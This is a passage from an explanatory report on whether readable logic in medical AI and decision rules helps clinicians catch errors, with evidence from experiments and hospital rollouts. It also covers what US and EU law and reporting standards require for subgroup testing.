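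Telling a language model which steps to follow helps somewhat. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on stroke treatment in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*. One component summarized the case, another took the model through four steps based on clinical guidelines, and a third made it choose among four answers. At the hospital with the most cases, the models' accuracy rose from 55–74% to 69–85%. The share of cases with at least one invented statement fell from 34% to 21%, and the share with an important omission fell from 39% to 25%.

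The models were older ones, such as DeepSeek-R1, and newer models may do better. But in the stroke system, the language model applies the four steps itself, so it can write them all down and still reach its answer another way. CDR-Agent avoids this weakness because a fixed program applies the rule, so the advice has to follow from the findings on the screen. Medical Heuristic Learning falls in between, because the language model adds a comment giving a medical reason for each branch of its program, and the software doesn't check whether that reason is true, but a clinician can ignore the comments and read the code that makes the decision.

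An auditor can test a model's stated reasons by changing the case. If the stated reason for a scan is that the child vomited, the auditor can delete the vomiting and run the model again. If the advice stays the same, the vomiting may not have mattered, though the child could also have a second finding that justifies a scan by itself. Changing a detail that isn't in the explanation, such as income, gives clearer evidence, because if the advice changes, the explanation was incomplete.

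### Testing outputs instead

If explanations have to be tested in this way, a hospital could skip them and test only the advice. Medicine accepts this elsewhere. Adding cystatin C to the kidney equation improved it, although nobody could fully explain why creatinine differed between groups. Liu and colleagues likewise don't require auditors to read a program's code.

Reading a rule isn't enough to check it, because how plausible a rule looks doesn't show whether it is right. Smoking lowers the predicted risk in the nausea score, and asthma lowers it in the pneumonia model. In both cases, something unhealthy appears to protect the patient. But deleting the asthma term makes the pneumonia model safer, while deleting the smoking term would only make the nausea score less accurate. A reader can tell the two terms apart only by knowing how hospitals treat people with asthma and what the prediction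 is for.

Thorough testing could also have caught the asthma error, although comparing predictions with outcomes would not have. The pneumonia records had 46 items per patient. An auditor could take a typical patient, change one item at a time, and list every change that moved the predicted risk in an unexpected direction. A computer can do this in moments, and the method works on a neural network. Testing all 1,035 pairs of items is still easy for a computer, but the results would be tedious for a doctor to review.

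Free text has no fixed list of possible inputs, so an auditor can test only the changes that come to mind. By contrast, each of PECARN's head injury rules uses only six yes-or-no findings, so a hospital can check the advice for all 64 combinations in an afternoon.

A hospital can therefore read some parts of a system and test the others. In a system like CDR-Agent, doctors can read the rule, and researchers can test how well the language model fills in the findings, as Narang and colleagues did. The doctor at the bedside can also compare the six answers on the screen with the child, though this check only helps if doctors notice wrong answers. For a model that reads X-rays, or a language model that gives advice straight from the notes, the hospital has to rely almost entirely on testing.

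## Does seeing the logic help clinicians catch errors and improve care?

A doctor who can read a system's logic and compare its six answers with the child on the bed may still miss a wrong answer, and noticing the error may not leave the child better off. Researchers have run experiments on how well people read models and catch their mistakes. Much of the evidence on patient care comes from hospitals that introduced a decision rule and counted what changed.

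### Reading a formula and missing its mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. The participants weren't experts and weren't making decisions about patients, but the design isolates the effect of seeing the logic, because everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, and only some also saw the formula with its weights. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight.

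To measure how well people could read the model, the researchers asked them to guess its prediction before they saw it. People who saw the two-feature formula came closest, and people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. A score with four yes-or-no terms, like the one for nausea, is probably still manageable, but a pneumonia model with 46 items per patient probably isn't, at least for someone who has to use it on the spot.

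The formula was also flawed because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two surplus bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. The researchers measured how far people's own estimates were from this bad prediction.

| Experiment | People | Set-up | Did people who saw the formula correct the error less? |
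|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

One possible reason is that people who could work out the model's prediction had already settled on a figure that was too high. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remained in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. That fits the finding that the warning removed the gap.

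The formula did help the researchers themselves find the flaw. They designed the unusual apartments after seeing how much weight the model gave to bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with an opaque model. Caruana and colleagues similarly found the asthma error by reading a model before anyone used it on patients. Readable logic seems more useful to someone inspecting a model than to someone using it on one case after another.

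### Clinicians and a deliberately biased AI

Clinicians might do better, because they know far more about patients than most people know about apartments. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause.

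The clinicians first judged two cases without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then judged six cases with an AI model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate in three of these, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. Half the clinicians also got an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The table gives the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

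| | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did much more harm than the standard one did good, and the heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the loss. The 95% confidence interval for the heatmaps' benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

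Malcom and Smith describe one of the biases in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and the heatmap highlighted irrelevant details such as low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the model was relying on bones, realize that it was in effect estimating age, and decide that age was a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. The error would surely be easier to catch in a written rule saying that pneumonia is likely at age 80 or over. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test such a rule, so their result counts against heatmaps more than against readable rules.

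### Language models that give reasons

A language model can give its reasons in words, which should be easier to check than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses in order, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

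Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures give little support for this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong answer 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only the diagnosis.

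Some of the benefit must have come from elsewhere. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it didn't, and radiologists who saw the reasoning were somewhat more likely to accept a correct diagnosis. Showing the reasoning still had an advantage after the team adjusted statistically for whether the model was right. But the effect was not significant when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. That restriction also removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

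The ranked list was the worst for catching errors. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. This is surprising, since doctors learn to list possible diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

Training doctors to question AI is another possible safeguard. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That half averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the physicians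 whose recommendations had no errors. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

The course evidently didn't prevent the harm, though it may have reduced it. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Experience somewhat protects clinicians from wrong advice. Sánchez describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product's would be, so the study can't show how often radiologists are misled in practice. In another experiment, the same wrong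 advice misled physicians about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

Errors of omission are even harder to catch. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. If a system explains only the spots it marks, readers have no explanation to check when it misses a cancer.

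Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received a chatbot's assessments and others didn't. When the researchers tried to tell the two groups' notes apart, they did no better than chance, so the doctors with the chatbot apparently didn't just copy its assessments. But comparing notes can't show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment.

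Simple changes to the way people use AI may do more than explanations. In the apartment experiments, the gap disappeared when people wrote down their own estimate first, and also when a message told them that the case was unusual. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes three experiments with invented tissue samples and favours warning people about AI error. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians most when they came before the physicians had formed their own ideas. Asking doctors to commit to an answer first may protect them from bad advice but also make them less willing to take good advice.

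### What happens when hospitals introduce a rule

Clinical decision rules are among the most readable forms of medical logic, so trials of their use show what logic that is both readable and accurate can achieve. The Ottawa ankle rules have been a success. Cowley and colleagues report that they reduced X-rays and costs, and that 70% of emergency clinicians in a Canadian and British survey said they used the rules frequently. The Canadian C-spine rule, for neck injuries, also reduced imaging in a trial.

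The Canadian CT head rule had good evidence behind it too, but it didn't reduce scanning. *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (Morgenstern, 2023) describes a 2010 trial that introduced the rule at six emergency departments and compared them with six others. It also cites two studies of the PECARN head injury rules, one from a place that scanned many children and one from Italy, where doctors scanned few.

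| Rule | Setting | Scanned before | Scanned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian CT head rule | Six departments with the rule | 63% | 76% |
| | Six departments without it | 68% | 74% |
| PECARN | A setting with much scanning | 21% | 15% |
| PECARN | Italy | 7.3% | 8.4% |

Morgenstern thinks the CT head rule may have done harm, because scanning rose by 13 percentage points in the departments that used it and by only 7 in the six comparison departments. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). It is safer to conclude that scanning was rising in both groups and the rule didn't stop it. Without the comparison departments, the rule would have looked much worse than it was.

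*Does implementation of the PECARN rules for minor head trauma improve patient-centered outcomes* (Sawaya, Wakil and colleagues, 2020) examines what happened when the emergency department of a university hospital in Beirut introduced the rules. The department used lectures and posters but had no team to follow up on the rules' use. Most of the doctors who saw these children had trained in family medicine or surgery. The study compared 425 children from the year before the change with 937 from the three years after.

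The share of children who had a CT scan fell from 21.6% to 18.6%, a change that could be due to chance. Among children under two it fell from 25.2% to 16.5%, which was statistically significant, while among older children it hardly changed (20.0% and 19.6%). This is only weak evidence that the infants' rule works better in practice. A significant change in just one group doesn't establish a difference between the groups, and comparing the two changes directly gives a p-value of about 0.11.

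The study had no comparison hospital, and the children in the later period were a little less ill. Doctors recorded an altered mental state as a symptom in 4% of them, down from 8% in the earlier period, and that difference alone could have reduced scanning. The drop in scans doesn't seem to have put children at risk, since about 7% came back within two weeks in both periods. Five of those who came back were admitted to hospital, one with a bleed beneath the skull, and none needed surgery.

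### Why an accurate rule can change nothing

The Beirut figures show how little a rule may be able to reduce scanning. Before the hospital introduced PECARN, 41 of its 92 scans were of children whom the rules would have classed as low-risk. Even if doctors had stopped scanning all of those children, the overall scanning rate would have fallen only to 12%. But the share of low-risk children they scanned fell only from 12% to 10%. The rules may have been right about these children, but few scanning decisions changed.

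A rule can also add scans. Many of the children whom PECARN's rules flag need only observation, but a doctor may take a positive finding as an instruction to scan. The change in the number of scans is roughly

extra scans = flagged patients newly scanned − cleared patients no longer scanned

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 children, and the rule clears 500 and flags 500. Before the rule, doctors scanned 20 of the cleared group and 100 of the flagged group. If they now follow the rule for half of those 20, they save 10 scans. If they also start scanning one in 40 of the 400 flagged children they used not to scan, they add 10. The rule has then changed 20 decisions, but the total number of scans is still 120.

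This is why a rule's effect depends so much on how often doctors already order scans. Where they scan many low-risk children, a rule can prevent many scans. In the Italian hospital, only 7% of children had a scan, so there were few to prevent, and doctors could scan many more of the children the rule flagged. The Canadian CT head rule's advice to scan everyone aged 65 or over also tends to add scans.

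Accurate AI can have as little effect. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians who used it benefited so little. They may have asked poor questions, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial with a modest improvement, and other work in which training or a more collaborative way of working may have increased the benefit.

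### An answer that is easy to check

AI has improved results in a setting where doctors didn't need to follow its logic. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez summarizes, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual two readers. It also cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), so the higher detection rate didn't come with more missed cancers. The trial didn't measure deaths.

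Sánchez suggests that whether doctors catch an AI's errors depends on the kind of answer it gives. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it. Checking a diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one, so a doctor who lacks the time or knowledge to make it can't easily check it either. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the studies with planted errors. If it is right, errors would also be easier to catch in a system like CDR-Agent, where the doctor checks whether the child vomited instead of whether a paragraph of reasoning is sound.

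Doctors can check an AI's answers only as long as they keep their own skill. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors working without AI found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group, so a change in patients could explain the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's errors should also test how well they perform without it.

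### Are rules better than doctors?

Morgenstern's main complaint is that researchers rarely compare decision aids with doctors' judgement. One review of decision aids in a leading emergency medicine journal found that only 15 of 131 studies had done so. Judgement did better in 29% of the comparisons and the aid in 10%, and most of the rest were equal or mixed. In another review of 31 studies covering 25 rules, no rule beat judgement on both sensitivity and specificity, and judgement beat a rule on both in one study.

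The rule usually catches more cases than doctors' judgement but gives more false alarms, and whether that is worth it depends on the injury. In one study of trainee doctors, the Ottawa ankle rule had a sensitivity of 89%, compared with 82% for the doctors' judgement, and a specificity of 26%, compared with 68%. For 100 ankles with ten fractures, using the rule would lead to about 38 more unneeded X-rays and less than one more fracture found. The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance, and the rule and the doctors each missed one fracture that mattered.

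The same kind of trade-off looks better for neck injuries. In one study, the Canadian C-spine rule caught every injury and cleared 44% of the uninjured patients, while doctors' judgement caught 92% of injuries and cleared 54% of the uninjured. If 20 of 1,000 patients had a neck injury, using the rule would catch one or two that the doctors missed, while about 98 more uninjured patients would be imaged. Many doctors would accept that, because a missed neck injury can paralyse someone. But the comparison depends on the researchers' choice to count a patient as cleared by judgement if the doctor put the risk below 5%. Many doctors would still order imaging at 4%.

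For children's head injuries, Morgenstern reports that doctors' judgement matched the PECARN rule on important injuries and would have led to far fewer scans. That is a serious argument against making doctors follow the rule to the letter, but a weaker one against having the rule, because the result comes from the doctors in that study and may not apply to others. The doctors in Beirut may have had more to gain from the rule, since few had specialized in emergency medicine and none in children's emergency medicine.

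Morgenstern also argues that a rule can hardly beat judgement when researchers build it by asking doctors what they look for and then discarding most of the list. This underrates the benefit of giving the remaining findings the same weight every time and never forgetting to ask about one. Morgenstern concedes that a rule might help in these ways, and that doctors have probably absorbed the Ottawa ankle rule by now. If they have, a new comparison could find no difference between the rule and judgement partly because the rule has already improved their judgement.

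Morgenstern also complains that rules look more certain than they are. MDCalc presents the RASP score, which estimates the risk of HIV after a needle injury, as an exact number with no confidence interval. Morgenstern learned the score and used it with many patients, but could later find only one source for it, which doesn't explain how the score was created.

A website could fix part of this by showing the confidence interval next to the result. For PECARN's infants' rule, it could show that the rule caught all 42 important injuries in its largest test but might still miss up to one in twelve. A doctor's judgement doesn't come with an interval either, and it is harder to test because few doctors write down a risk before they see the scan. The complaint applies more strongly to a language model, because its wrong answers can read as fluently as its right ones.

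### Clinicians' part in building and monitoring

If clinicians often miss a model's errors at the bedside, they may be more useful before the model is in use, when there is time to look for errors. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 published frameworks for developing, testing or reporting these tools. Nine make no recommendation about clinicians. Most of the others treat clinicians as users who need training and a usable interface. Fewer treat them as experts whose knowledge could improve the tool.

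| Stage | What frameworks suggest for clinicians as experts |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Four recommend clinical input, for instance to make sure that the need is real |
| Preparing the data | Nothing |
| Building the model | Two suggest that experts help to choose the variables |
| Testing before live use | Two suggest that experts review predictions and explanations for errors |
| Clinical trials | One suggests that experts explain the setting |
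| Monitoring after launch | Nothing |

None of the formal reporting guidelines treats clinicians as experts. The guidelines cover only what a published study should report, but Evans and colleagues worry that developers use them as instructions and leave out whatever isn't in them. The review covers what the documents recommend, so it can't show whether tools built with more clinical input work better.

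The gap in data preparation is the oddest, given the errors it has led to. A ward doctor could have told the pneumonia researchers that patients with asthma went straight to intensive care, or that a recorded heart rate of 0 didn't mean the heart had stopped. Evans and colleagues add that clinicians know how diagnoses get coded and how treatment differs between hospitals.

For monitoring, they suggest a way to report concerns from within the software, provided it doesn't overload staff and the supplier acts on the reports. Such reports would catch the strange individual case, like the girl whose skull fracture the older children's rule didn't take into account. They are less likely to reveal a model that is wrong too often, so somebody also has to count the outcomes. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, as Sánchez notes, and hospitals used the first Epic sepsis model routinely without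 recognizing how poorly it performed.

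## What do law and professional standards require to be shown?

Neither US federal law nor the European Union's AI Act requires a hospital to test an AI system on each group of its own patients before using it. Most of the rules cover what the developer must tell the hospital, and one of the main US rules ends on December 28, 2026.

Federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in non-statutory documents, as Executive Order 14434 requires (FDA, 2026). Anyone looking up the current US rules should therefore search for both terms.

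### Software whose advice a doctor can review

The FDA regulates some medical software as a device. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted certain decision software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on who qualifies. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal from something like a laboratory instrument or an ECG machine.
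2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

A program that applies the Ottawa ankle rules easily meets the conditions. A model that reads hip X-rays fails the first condition, however well its output is explained. For a language model that reads a nurse's note, most of the argument will be about the fourth condition.

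According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. A doctor could learn from this that the derivation study had few infants. But a developer can fully describe a validation that did not look at infants separately.

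The January 2026 guidance relaxed the FDA's earlier reading in two ways. Software that gives only one recommendation used to risk losing the exemption. Hooper Lundy, another law firm, reports that the FDA will no longer enforce device requirements against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. The agency also removed most of the language that automatically disqualified software for urgent decisions, though one such statement remains, possibly by oversight, according to the National Law Review. The FDA will now consider urgency and the degree of automation when it judges whether a doctor can review the advice. This seems sensible, since urgency limits how much a doctor can review.

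The statutory test depends on what the software is intended to allow. It doesn't require evidence that doctors catch the software's errors, and in the experiments with planted errors, doctors often missed them. A readable rule can therefore avoid device review even if nobody has checked how it performs in any subgroup. That may be acceptable for a rule with six yes-or-no findings, but is harder to defend for a long program that is readable only in principle.

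### The anti-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly every American hospital. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The definition covers tools that aren't automated, so it includes paper scores as well as language models.

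The rule bars a hospital from discriminating through its use of such a tool. Since May 2025, the hospital has also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

In an October 2025 ruling in a case about gender identity, a federal court vacated some provisions of the 2024 rule. The US health department (HHS, 2026) confirmed in June that it will not enforce those provisions and that the others remain in force. The basic duties on decision tools therefore still apply.

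The duty to identify tools applies only to those that use a protected characteristic as an input. It covers the 2009 kidney equation, which used race, and the PECARN head injury rules, which use age. The regulation doesn't ban race as an input, so it doesn't settle the dispute over race adjustment. The San Francisco Syncope Rule uses none of the protected characteristics, so a hospital that checked only for those inputs would never have examined it, despite its poor results in New York. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but a hospital can meet the duty to identify tools without ever comparing results between groups.

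Some groups that matter medically have no clear legal protection. In the imaginary hospital's audit, the triage tool did worst for patients on beta-blockers. Taking a beta-blocker isn't a protected characteristic, though some of those patients might qualify as disabled because of their heart disease.

### The label that is about to disappear

Since January 2025, federally certified record systems have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to hospitals for each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists attributes such as who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, the data used to train it, and how well it performs. Several cover fairness, including how the developer measured it and the results. In a letter opposing the repeal of this requirement, the California Attorney General (2026) compared this information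 to a nutrition label.

Developers had to fill in the label, but for some items, including validity and fairness in outside data, they could state that no information was available instead of running the test.

On October 28, 2026, the health department's technology office, ONC, published a rule that removes the label and a related duty to manage the tools' risks. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as December 28, so both requirements remain in force until then. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria. It removed only 14, but went ahead with dropping the label.

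ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC's proposal had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule will save $1.55 billion. That is the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity, and it covers every change in the rule, so it doesn't show what the labels cost.

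The first reason is probably true. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the label's main readers are the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. Doctors don't read the validation study behind the Ottawa ankle rules during a shift either, and that isn't a reason to withhold it.

The last reason is weaker, because the other two protections have gaps where the label was useful. Many tools inside record systems are exempt from FDA review. When HHS issued the anti-discrimination rule, it said it would judge whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable partly by whether the developer had told the hospital about the tool's inputs or its potential for discrimination. Without the label, developers will have told fewer hospitals, and it will be harder to blame hospitals for not acting.

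Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital system may get them, but a rural hospital with only one available supplier has less bargaining power.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body, which covers most diagnostic software. The developer of a high-risk system has to do the following:

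- Use training and test data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people the system is for, allowing for the setting where it will be used, and examine the data for biases.
- Provide instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limits, including, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people.
- Design the system so that a person can understand its limits, watch for overreliance on it, and override or stop it.

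Hospitals must also follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and make sure that any input data they control are representative enough for the system's purpose.

None of this applies to medical systems yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and delayed the start, which the European Parliament says is meant to ensure that the necessary standards are ready. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices begin on August 2, 2028. The Act's list of stand-alone uses includes the triage of emergency patients, so the earlier date would probably apply to the imaginary hospital's tool, while the later one would apply to a model that reads X-rays. Until then, the ordinary law on devices governs European medical AI.

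The rules themselves may also change. Before the Omnibus was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) wrote that AI medical devices would remain high-risk, but that a pending revision of European device law could make the device rules the main framework instead.

To compare results by ethnicity, hospitals must process data that European privacy law restricts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing such data to detect bias, a change that could help auditors sooner than the rest of the Omnibus.

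The phrase "sufficiently representative" doesn't specify how many patients from each group the data must include. Suppose 3% of a hospital's patients need an interpreter, and so do 3% of the patients in a developer's test data. The data are representative in this respect, but if they include 1,000 serious cases, only about 30 are in that group. To judge the system's performance for that group, the developer would need to recruit more of those patients than a representative sample contains.

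### Reporting and appraisal standards

Researchers have written standards that are more specific about subgroups than the laws are. TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for authors who report a prediction model. PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps reviewers judge how far to trust such a model. STANDING Together (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) covers the datasets used in medical AI.

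| Standard | Form | What it asks about subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | 27 checklist items | Describe known health inequalities, explain any methods used to address fairness, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups |
| PROBAST+AI | 16 questions on how a model was developed and 18 on how it was tested | Judge whether the patients, findings, outcomes and analysis suit the people the model is for |
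| STANDING Together | 18 recommendations for documenting datasets and 11 for using them | State who is in the data and who is missing, identify groups at risk of worse performance in advance, and evaluate the system in those groups |

TRIPOD+AI's recommendation to report confidence intervals for subgroups is valuable because a wide interval shows when a group is too small for a precise estimate. But a study can follow the checklist and still establish little. For example, it could report a sensitivity of 85% for older patients with an interval from 50% to 98%.

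PROBAST+AI goes further because reviewers can use it to give a study a lower rating. But it has no separate pass mark for each subgroup, so a model can get a good overall rating even when its performance in one group is unknown.

Of the three, STANDING Together comes closest to an audit. It recommends that dataset users name the groups beforehand and then test the AI in each one. It also covers groups that an anti-discrimination law might miss, because users choose the groups based on who could be harmed in a particular use. All three standards are voluntary unless a journal, funder or buyer requires them.

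### How often do developers report subgroups?

Published counts suggest that the public records of most AI medical devices lack subgroup data. Windecker and colleagues, in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), examined the public records of 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505. Of these, 145 had data by sex (29% of the 505, or 16% of all 903) and 117 addressed age groups (23% of the 505, or 13% of all 903).

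Race and ethnicity are reported even less often. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined documents for 692 devices authorized between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the documents reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, which is much less demanding than reporting how well the device worked for each group.

These counts come from public summaries, and developers may have given the FDA more information than the summaries contain. This makes little difference to a hospital deciding whether to buy a device, because it sees only the summary. The counts also predate the newest devices and leave out software exempt from review.

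Journal articles have had similar gaps. Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) reviewed 164 studies that built machine learning models from health records, and 64% did not report race or ethnicity. Those studies all predate TRIPOD+AI, which was written to address this problem, so they can't show whether it has worked.

### Disclosure and a local test

Even perfect disclosure would describe only the hospitals where the developer tested the system. An accurate label reporting the second Epic sepsis model's results at Emory would have misled a doctor in Michigan, where the model needed a much lower threshold. A tool's performance for a single subgroup can also differ between hospitals. If nurses at one hospital write full notes for patients who need an interpreter and nurses at another write two lines, a tool that reads notes may work for those patients only at the first hospital.

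Many hospitals already test models locally without being required to. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% said they had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had evaluated them for bias. Because the hospitals reported this themselves, some could have counted a cursory check. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test. If testing stays voluntary, patients at poorer hospitals will probably be the ones treated with untested tools.

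### Should subgroup tests be compulsory?

The uneven uptake is a good argument for making subgroup testing a legal duty. Another is that developers have little reason to look for failures. A developer that tests ten subgroups and finds two failures has awkward results to disclose, while one that never tested can truthfully write "not available". A legal duty would remove this advantage of not testing.

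Outside checks can also reveal facts that nobody would have volunteered. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records released through a lawsuit show that the government sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after human review, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. This isn't an error rate, because a system may be designed to pass doubtful requests to a person, but the public wouldn't have had even this figure without a required record.

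The best argument against a legal requirement to test tools in each subgroup is that small subgroups have too few cases to judge a tool's accuracy. A hospital a tenth the size of the imaginary one, with the same mix of patients, would see about four serious cases a year among patients who need an interpreter. If the law required the whole confidence interval for sensitivity in this group to be above 80%, the hospital would need more than 25 years of cases to have a good chance of passing a tool whose true sensitivity is 90%.

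Lawmakers could weaken the standard by requiring only that a hospital find no significant difference between groups. A small hospital has too few patients to detect most differences, so it would nearly always pass however the tool performed, and a meaningless result would have legal backing.

Requiring these tests has other drawbacks. A hospital without statisticians might give up a useful tool, and its patients would then depend on unaided judgement that nobody has tested by subgroup either. Having to test every new version could discourage developers from releasing improvements. If hospitals commission test reports only to have something on file, few people may read them, which was ONC's complaint about labels. It would also be odd to require these tests for an AI system but not for a printed score that does the same job.

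These objections are strong against making each hospital prove safety in each subgroup, but much weaker against requiring somebody to do the test. Thirty small hospitals that use the same version would together have about 120 of those serious cases in a year. The developer can best combine them, since it knows its customers. A law could require it to combine the cases and publish, for each group, the number of cases, the number caught and the confidence interval, with "not enough evidence" as a permitted result.

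Pooled figures could still mask one hospital where the tool fails, so each hospital would also need to do a smaller check. The hospital could count how often the tool's inputs are missing and how often the tool flags patients in each group. Neither count requires waiting for outcomes, and a small hospital could do both in its first months with the tool. A large hospital with hundreds of serious cases could reasonably be required to do the full test.

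In the United States, part of this might not need a new law. The anti-discrimination rule already requires "reasonable efforts", and HHS could issue guidance on what counts as reasonable for a hospital of a given size. The guidance would cover only tools that use a protected characteristic as an input, unless HHS also widened the duty to identify tools.
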